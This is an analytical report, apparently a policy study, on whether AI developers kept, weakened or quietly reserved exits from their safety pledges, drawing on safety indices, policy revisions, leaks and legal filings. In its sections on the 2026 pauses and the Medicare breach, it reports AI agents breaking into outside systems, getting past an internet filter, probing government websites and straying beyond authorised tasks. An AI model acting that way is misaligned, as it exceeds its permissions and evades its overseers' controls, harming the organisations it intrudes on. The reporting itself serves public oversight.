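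Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, also scored higher than the other ten companies, at 74.4% against 40.7%. Neither comparison shows that signing changed what a company did, because a company such as OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly if the White House had never asked.

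### Why missing disclosure is not proof of a breach

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could fulfill the other seven in private and score zero on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might have good reasons for silence, since a detailed account of how it protects its model weights would help a thief, and it may not have the right to reveal what it has told a government. They also point out that companies delete old documents or make them hard to find, so a search can miss evidence.

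How much an official can learn from a company's silence depends on how likely the company would be to publish the fact that it had kept its promise. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 60 secure their weights as promised, but only 12 of them publish the details. The other 88 companies are silent, and 48 of them, or 55%, are keeping the promise. A company's silence would therefore lower an official's estimate that it is keeping the promise only from 60% to 55%.

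Rewards for outsiders who report flaws differ from model-weight security because they work only if outsiders know about them. If 60 of 100 companies kept this promise and four in five of those said so publicly, 48 would disclose it and 52 would not. Only 12 of those 52, or 23%, would be keeping the promise. The average of 34% for this commitment is therefore better evidence of neglect than the lower figure for model-weight security.

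The public reporting commitment comes closest to a direct test, because a company can break it by publishing nothing. Wang and colleagues found no published safety evaluations from eleven of the sixteen companies. This may not always be a breach, since the commitment covered only major new models above a stated level of capability, and some of the companies mainly use other developers' models.

A high score can mislead too. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. They credited any constructive step, even when the company's other actions contradicted it. Governments can best use the scores to measure how much they are taking on trust, which is nearly everything in the case of model-weight security.

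### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader and more recent. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

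Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+. It scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of systems that might threaten humanity. The best grade in that area was a D+, and six of the nine companies received an F, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

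The index has several weaknesses as evidence about pledges. eWeek cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's score. Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, runs Encode, which advocates AI regulation. A company that opposes regulation could reasonably object to such reviewers, though their advocacy does not make their grades wrong.

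These scores also depend on what companies disclose. The institute supplemented public documents with a survey, which only five of the nine companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and this group includes all three companies that failed. Those three may have had little safety work to describe, or they may have lost marks for work they did not disclose.

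A more basic problem for a government relying on a pledge is that the index grades a company's safety practices, not whether it kept its pledges. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later. Between the two editions it dropped an important promise to pause training. The reviewers criticised this, but Anthropic still finished first. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the indicators had changed.

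In its written findings, the institute addresses promises more directly, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Comparing the wording before and after each change helps show whether they were right.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

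Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outpaced the company's safety procedures.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) grouped safeguards into levels. The third, ASL-3, included security strong enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. If a model in training turned out to be at least as capable as one that needed this protection, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

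Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations describe what would keep catastrophic risks low, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but only for "highly capable" models, which it defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The table compares the two versions for such a model when its safeguards are not ready.

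| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors | Restrict release and further training | Delay for as long as the significant lead lasts |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Restrict release and further training | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| The race is close and one competitor is careless | Restrict release and further training, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements under a footnote | No promise to delay |

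Anthropic no longer pledges to pause when it is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when a government would most want such a pledge to hold.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge even though version 2.2 of its policy already contained an escape clause. A footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Instead of using the clause, Anthropic rewrote the policy because it anticipated a similar problem, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

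Anthropic followed its own rules for amendments, which required the board's approval and public notice. A government that had studied the escape clause in the footnote might still have concluded that the pause pledge would last until a competitor did something reckless, but the power to amend the policy turned out to matter more than that clause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version of its policy. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, since RAND had judged protection against the most capable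 states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those requirements loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Firstpost reported that the company had also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. One participant in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so from the start. The footnote weakens this criticism a little, because the policy was never wholly unconditional. But the condition in the footnote had not been met when Anthropic withdrew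 the promise, so the critics are right that the change was large.

Anthropic has since softened the wording. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April 2026, it made clear that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy (Anthropic, 2026). By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had added a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the policy doesn't list. This gives some idea of the company's intentions, but it could strongly consider a pause, decide against it and still keep its word.

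Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks that other developers create, its board and an outside trust must approve the report. The trust has since gained the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. A government therefore has less assurance than before that Anthropic would stop, though it gets more information about why the company is continuing.

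### Smaller changes and a missed deadline

Some changes attract much less attention. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed what the ASL-3 security standard had to cover. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model that same month. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning those who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. This was a reinterpretation, because the promise to meet ASL-3 security remained but required less. Anthropic published the change, but a government that checked only whether the company had met ASL-3 would have missed it.

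Anthropic also disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Its first policy had required tests at least every three months. The company said the extra time had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The delay was trivial, and a company that reports one is probably more trustworthy than a company that reports nothing. But the episode shows that a developer can respond to a missed target by relaxing it, and a government would need to follow the policy's change log to notice.

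### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 sorted models into four levels of risk, from low to critical, after safeguards were applied. Under the framework, "only models with a post-mitigation score of ‘medium’ or below can be deployed".

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a rule that models with high capability must have adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI also wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

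OpenAI's clause partly withdrew the 2023 promise by making a firm rule conditional. Adding an escape clause is different from using it, however, and governments can watch for the conditions that would trigger it. They can usually see a competitor's release, and they would hear about OpenAI's response because the clause requires an announcement. This makes the clause better than an undisclosed plan to do the same thing. Anthropic's footnote was looser in one respect, because it could apply when a competitor was only about to pass a threshold, which outsiders might not be able to check.

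The clause's weak point is that OpenAI itself judges whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable and whether an adjustment adds to the overall risk. The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to make its thresholds enforceable from outside and to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers. If several developers adopted similar clauses, a single reckless release would also allow all of them to lower their safeguards at once, even if each stayed a little more careful than the developer responsible.

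### Bans on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited using its models for "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the second phrase. The new policy still prohibited customers from using the service to "develop or use weapons". OpenAI said the revision was meant to make its rules clearer, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency secure widely used software.

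OpenAI's revision withdrew a promise, although the company described it differently. The new wording allowed a defence ministry's logistics office to use the product, which the old wording had prohibited. OpenAI kept its ban on weapons, a separate promise, in that revision. By June 2025 the company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

Google changed its pledge more openly. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, including "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google removed the list. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. James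 Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, explained in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025) that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

A list of banned uses is much easier to check than a promise of oversight. A contract to build a targeting system would have clearly breached the 2018 text, but under the 2025 text Google could sign it and argue that its oversight was appropriate.

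The Future of Life Institute describes these changes as part of a wider move towards defence work between 2024 and 2026, which it says also included Anthropic and Meta. Such a change gives a government's defence ministry another supplier, even if another part of the same government would have preferred to keep the ban. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon was over limits that the company had kept.

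### Who gained and who had relied on the old text

| Change | Kind | Who gained | Who may have relied on the old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its general pause pledge, February 2026 | Withdrawal | Anthropic, and customers who would have lost access during a pause | Governments that counted the policy towards the Seoul commitments |
| Anthropic narrows ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Reinterpretation | Anthropic, which had less to protect against | Anyone who treated ASL-3 as a fixed standard |
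| Anthropic finishes tests three days late, 2024 | Missed deadline | Anthropic's testers, who had more time | Officials expecting results every three months |
| OpenAI adds a clause on careless competitors, April 2025 | Partial withdrawal; an escape clause added but not used | OpenAI, if a competitor releases a dangerous model | Governments that expected its thresholds to hold whatever competitors did |
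| OpenAI drops its ban on military use, January 2024 | Withdrawal | OpenAI and defence agencies | Users and staff who objected to military work |
| Google drops its list of banned applications, February 2025 | Withdrawal | Google and defence agencies | Employees who had protested in 2018, and human rights groups |

In each of these cases, the company used a general power to rewrite its policies, which no outside event had to trigger, rather than a stated escape clause. This is unwelcome for governments, because with a good escape clause they know in advance what would release a company from its promise.

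Anthropic's withdrawal has the clearest connection to a promise made to governments. The company wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy "helps satisfy" its White House and Seoul commitments. Unlike the Seoul text, version 3.0 contains no general promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high, so the two are at least in tension. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons, which it did, and nobody has the authority to decide whether version 3.0 is consistent with the Seoul commitments.

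In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the basic level. The governance commitments in version 3.0 do not include that promise. Officials can read the new public reports instead, but these appear only every few months and are a poor substitute for a direct warning.

It is much harder to show that any government gave up a particular law because of the pledges' earlier versions. Anthropic believes that policies like its own helped inspire the laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks. If so, its pledge encouraged some regulation before the company weakened the pledge. Those laws now require developers to keep a framework, but one with a weaker promise to pause can still meet the duty to publish.

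### Does restraint help careless competitors?

Anthropic's main defence is that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argues that if others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Han and colleagues' racing model supports part of this argument, because a developer that works safely in the model can lose the whole prize to a faster competitor.

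The argument depends on facts that officials can try to check. Competitors must be close enough to overtake a developer that pauses, and they must be less careful than it is. Staying at the frontier must also allow the developer to reduce the danger by more than its own models add to it. Anthropic has retained a promise to delay when it has a clear lead, which is consistent with the argument. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has such a lead, and a company under commercial pressure is likely to see competitors close behind.

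Critics reasonably reply that the competition was foreseeable in 2023, and that the purpose of a pause pledge was to bind the company when pausing became expensive. A promise that lasts only until competitors catch up gives a government little protection during a race. Every developer can also justify continuing by pointing to the others. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each decline to pause because the other two might not, all three will continue even if each would have preferred a joint pause.

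Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who served on the index's review panel, went further and accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His accusation goes beyond what version 3.0 states, because Anthropic still has to explain why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks, although the company makes that judgement itself.

One sign of a company's sincerity is whether it supports rules that would also bind its competitors, since such rules would remove the competitive disadvantage it complains about. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommended that outside bodies decide whether every relevant developer's safety case is adequate. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with calling for global institutions that could slow development. But it also found that the public reassurances of leaders at OpenAI,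 Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. A government should give a company's argument about competitors less weight if that company is also lobbying against a common rule.

The argument for dropping the military bans is different because Google's executives were worried about which countries would lead in AI, as well as about careless companies. A democracy that wants better defence technology may agree with them. That is a reason to abandon the promise, but it does not help anyone who had relied on it.

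### The pauses of 2026

Events after the index stopped collecting evidence in June don't fully fit a pattern of steady retreat from safety pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, at a real sacrifice, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to sell.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August the company disclosed a two-week pause in some of the training of models meant for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

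Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an AI agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within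 its authorised tasks.

| Decision | Most likely cause | Could a pledge explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts internal work on Astra, August | A capability assessment, soon after the Hugging Face attack | Partly, since its framework requires safeguards during development at the critical level |
| OpenAI pauses training for release, August | The Hugging Face attack | Weakly |
| Anthropic pauses tests and risky training, August | Break-ins by its own models | Weakly, since it had dropped its general pause pledge in February |
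| OpenAI's broader pause, September | Further incidents involving its agents | Weakly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | Possibly, but outside pressure was also high |

The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence that a pledge affected conduct. OpenAI had set a critical level in its framework in advance, and it tightened controls after concluding that a model might have reached that level. But its models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so it had strong reasons to tighten security anyway. Nobody can know what it would have done with the same test result if the attack hadn't happened.

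The other pauses look more like ordinary responses to accidents. A developer whose models break into other companies' systems faces lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation, and it may not know whether its own systems are secure. It has good reasons to stop and repair them even without a pledge, much as the chemical companies had reasons of their own to prevent accidents.

Outside pressure increased during September. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several AI companies, according to Axios. The Senate inquiry began after OpenAI's first restrictions in August, so these inquiries explain those restrictions less easily than they might explain the company's later caution. Their influence on the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to separate from that of the test results.

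In February, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, and in August it paused some of its work. The August pause complicates the arguments of both sides in the debate about version 3.0. The company's supporters can argue that the withdrawal did not make it reckless. Critics can answer that it stopped particular tests and training environments for several weeks after its models had harmed someone, whereas the old pledge was supposed to stop training before a dangerous model could do any harm.

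The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what the Seoul signatories promised, because OpenAI gave up a planned release after its own tests found a problem. OpenAI probably gave up less than it appears, since it had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only that month and could keep earning money from it. The public has not seen the test results or the rule OpenAI applied to them. If the company published both, officials could check whether the rule would require the same decision about its next model.

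## What internal records and legal filings show about undisclosed options

A company that hides an option leaves it out of its published policies, so evidence of it has to come from other records. Staff leak emails, parliaments and courts release documents, and securities law requires companies to warn investors about risks they would rather not publicize.

An internal record or legal filing may show that a company plans to abandon a pledge, as when board minutes record a decision to release the next model regardless of test results. It may show only that the company has reserved the right to abandon the pledge if necessary, without deciding whether to do so. Or it may show neglect, where the company did too little to keep the pledge without ever deciding to abandon it.

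A government needs to know whether a company is neglecting its pledge, planning to abandon it, or merely reserving the right to do so. Inspectors can find neglect early, and a deadline may correct it. Inspections are much less useful against a planned exit, because the company may pass every one until the day it abandons the pledge. If the company has only reserved the right, officials can ask what would make it use that right and watch for those conditions.

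### Security warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that it would test major new models for dangerous abilities and guard unreleased ones against theft. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on 29 September 2026, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

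Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The newspaper's reporters saw messages, so the warnings themselves are hard to dispute. The claim that nothing changed depends on the accounts of anonymous employees, and the article discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

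The emails show executives putting a release date ahead of a safeguard. This is best described as neglect, because no one in the emails decides to abandon a pledge or even mentions one. The neglect is still serious, because the executives knew about the risk.

A Reuters investigation from November, published by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, supports this reading. Five people said that staff had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Three said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test new models. OpenAI replied that it now conducts these reviews regularly and invests heavily in security. One person said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, which it would be unlikely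 to do if it secretly intended to give up on security.

OpenAI also did not publicly disclose an earlier hack of its systems. Its executives told staff and the board about it in April 2023, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), a Hungarian news report. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer data, and they did not tell the FBI because they saw no threat to national security. NDTV adds that the hacker took details about GPT-4, though OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

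Three months later, OpenAI promised the White House that it would guard its models. The break-in it had not disclosed was a fact rather than an option, but hiding either can have the same effect on a government. Officials who did not know about the break-in would have underestimated the chance of a security failure.

### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

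When Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month, he wrote that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. According to Portfolio, OpenAI disbanded the team after failing to agree with the team's leaders about safety. Altman replied publicly to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team could expect 20 over four years. Those 20 units would be only 2% of the company's total if it grew to 1,000. OpenAI also set no yearly amounts, so it could have supplied most of the computing power shortly before July 2027 and still kept its promise.

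A shortfall in the first year was therefore not strictly a breach, though once OpenAI disbanded the team, it was very hard to see how the company would make up the difference. On the evidence so far, executives neglected a promise whose wording let them put it off, but none of this shows that they intended in 2023 to withhold the computing power.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a newer figure to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026. He said alignment work now took a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's total computing power, a share that had "substantially increased", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has far more computing power than it had in 2023, so this may well exceed the original promise in absolute terms. But when Kwon spoke, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was using about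 7,000 specialised chips to search old records for misbehaviour by its models. If his figure included that search, some of the increase went to investigating failures rather than to the promised research.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) puts Anthropic's nearest equivalent at about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in a sample week in July. Kwon gave a share of all computing power, so we can't tell from the two numbers which company does more.

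### The Medicare notification

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model broke into a statistics portal while researching medical spending. The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 23 November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from these records, using Australian time.

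| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
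| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

In 2023, OpenAI promised to share information about risks with governments, but the promise set no deadline for telling a government that a model had broken into its systems. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Australia was relying on OpenAI's judgement because the company had no rule to follow.

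Kwon apologised and said the delay occurred because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking, and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. Both reasons may be true, but the released documents come from the Australian side, so they cannot show what OpenAI's staff discussed between 12 August and 10 September.

The delay looks more like neglect than a plan to conceal the breach, because OpenAI reported it without being forced to, and Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered it otherwise. Still, OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days and could choose when to report it, as any developer can if the law sets no deadline.

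The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't find out for another eight days. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". There may have been a good security reason for this, but it also made officials partly responsible for keeping the public uninformed. This is a mild form of entrapment, since ministers later had to explain the government's silence as well as OpenAI's.

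OpenAI has since changed its practice, and Kwon said it had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. He said the company would welcome compulsory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would welcome it too and would already notify Australia within days.

### Lobbying behind a public position

In the spring of 2023, Altman travelled the world calling for AI regulation. That June, Time reported on documents it had obtained from the European Commission about OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had sent European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. Lawmakers were then considering whether to put general-purpose models in the high-risk category, which carried heavy legal duties.

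OpenAI told Time that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's aim of making AI safe. A company can want regulation and oppose a particular clause without contradicting itself. The paper also came several months before Altman's tour and ten months before the White House commitments, so OpenAI was not breaking a promise to a government.

The paper shows a company trying to stay free of a legal duty, which is closest to reserving a right. The Commission knew OpenAI's position because it had received the paper, but the public did not, nor did any other government that judged OpenAI by Altman's speeches.

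Critics make a similar accusation against Anthropic. According to a summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an online forum discussion, the company opposed independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. Some of this opposition was public. In 2024 Anthropic published a letter asking California's legislature to remove pre-harm enforcement from a proposed AI law. A government can take a publicly stated position into account, even if it doesn't welcome it.

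### The argument inside Anthropic over its pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general pause pledge. The employee who led the drafting of the new policy wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had been "pushing for this change for about a year", or since around February 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the policy, which still promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. An official who read that version had no way of knowing that someone with influence over the policy wanted to remove the promise.

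One employee's campaign does not show what the company planned, and Anthropic has not said when its leaders were persuaded. If they agreed only in early 2026, they used a right to revise the policy that they had kept, but if they agreed before May 2025, they issued a promise they already meant to withdraw. The employee noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

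Private conversations may have strengthened that impression. A participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and had said at most that the company would revise it as it learned more. If this one person's memory is accurate, the informal assurance was firmer than the written policy, which had an escape clause about competitors.

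### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, known as an S-1. Investors can sue if it contains false statements or leaves out important facts. This makes an S-1 harder to embellish than a safety pledge, but it also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because adding a warning does them little harm and could prevent a lawsuit.

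Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks when they go public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's warning that it may not have time to evaluate and safeguard new models is therefore weak evidence of its intentions, as is its statement that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards are adequate (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

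Anthropic's statements about money are more informative. In a draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, the company described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear. It said new models drive its revenue, and that a developer can stay at the frontier only by releasing them in a "continuous and overlapping cadence". In the final version, Anthropic warns that it might have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

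Anthropic's fixed costs would make a pause even more expensive. It has agreed to pay for about $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, and it can't cancel most of those agreements. Its income mostly depends on how much customers use its models. If it lost customers to newer models during a three-month pause in releases, it would earn less but still owe the same amount for computing. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could probably afford one pause, but several would be much harder.

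However, Anthropic had already publicly dropped its general pause pledge, so the S-1 does not reveal a secret plan. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Amodei took much the same position in September, when he committed Anthropic to outside evaluators but not to slowing down alone. On this point, the company told investors and governments the same thing.

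The contrast with version 2.2 of the policy, from 2025, is much sharper, because a pause under that version would have interrupted the releases on which Anthropic says its revenue depends. Anthropic would dispute that safety and revenue conflict this much, since it also told investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy AI. Mowshowitz thought the S-1 understated the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a government that read only the S-1 would underestimate how much Anthropic might sacrifice.

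The S-1 is also relevant to an internal check that governments may be counting on. Under the current policy, Anthropic needs its outside trust's approval for any risk report that justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to other developers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as giving the founders just over half of the votes on ordinary matters through a single share, and as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Nothing suggests that they intend to, but they have reserved the right, so a government that treated the trust as fully independent would be relying on it too heavily.

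### Evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its founding purpose. Lawsuits can reveal emails that their writers never expected outsiders to read, although each side chooses the ones that help its case.

One email from the dispute comes closer to showing a plan than any of the records above. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building advanced AI. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing helped with recruitment for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup."

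OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had known and agreed. Sutskever also had a safety reason, since he feared that open research could help someone unscrupulous build a dangerous system. The change may have been wise, but researchers who joined because of the promised openness had not been told that it was expected to end. Government officials are in the same position when they rely on a pledge that executives privately expect to lapse.

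The court record also includes private notes that Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in 2017. He worried that telling Musk they were committed to a non-profit would prove to be a lie if they changed the company's structure a few months later. OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control. The notes show that the founders were still undecided, which is better evidence that they kept an option open than that they had a plan. The notes also concern an assurance to a co-founder about corporate structure, which is quite different from a safety pledge to a government.

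### How much weight the records can bear

Most of these classifications are provisional, because a single further document could change them.

| Record | Present classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security emails | Neglect | A decision by executives not to apply the company's own safety framework |
| The 20% of computing power | Neglect | A 2023 budget that never included it |
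| The Medicare delay | Neglect | Messages from August about keeping the breach quiet |
| OpenAI's paper on the AI Act | Reserved right | Evidence that it opposed any binding rules |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Reserved right | Proof that its leaders had agreed to withdraw it before May 2025 |
| Sutskever's email on openness | Close to a plan | A public statement at the time that the openness was temporary |

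Leaks are also a poor sample of what companies say in private. An employee has a strong reason to leak an email that contradicts a pledge and almost none to leak one that agrees with it. For example, 90 of 100 pledges might match what executives say in private. If staff leaked five of the ten contradictions and one of the 90 matches, five of the six leaked records would contradict a pledge, although executives had contradicted only a tenth of the pledges. Nobody has counted the matches for AI companies, so these cases can show that private positions sometimes differ from public ones, but not how often.

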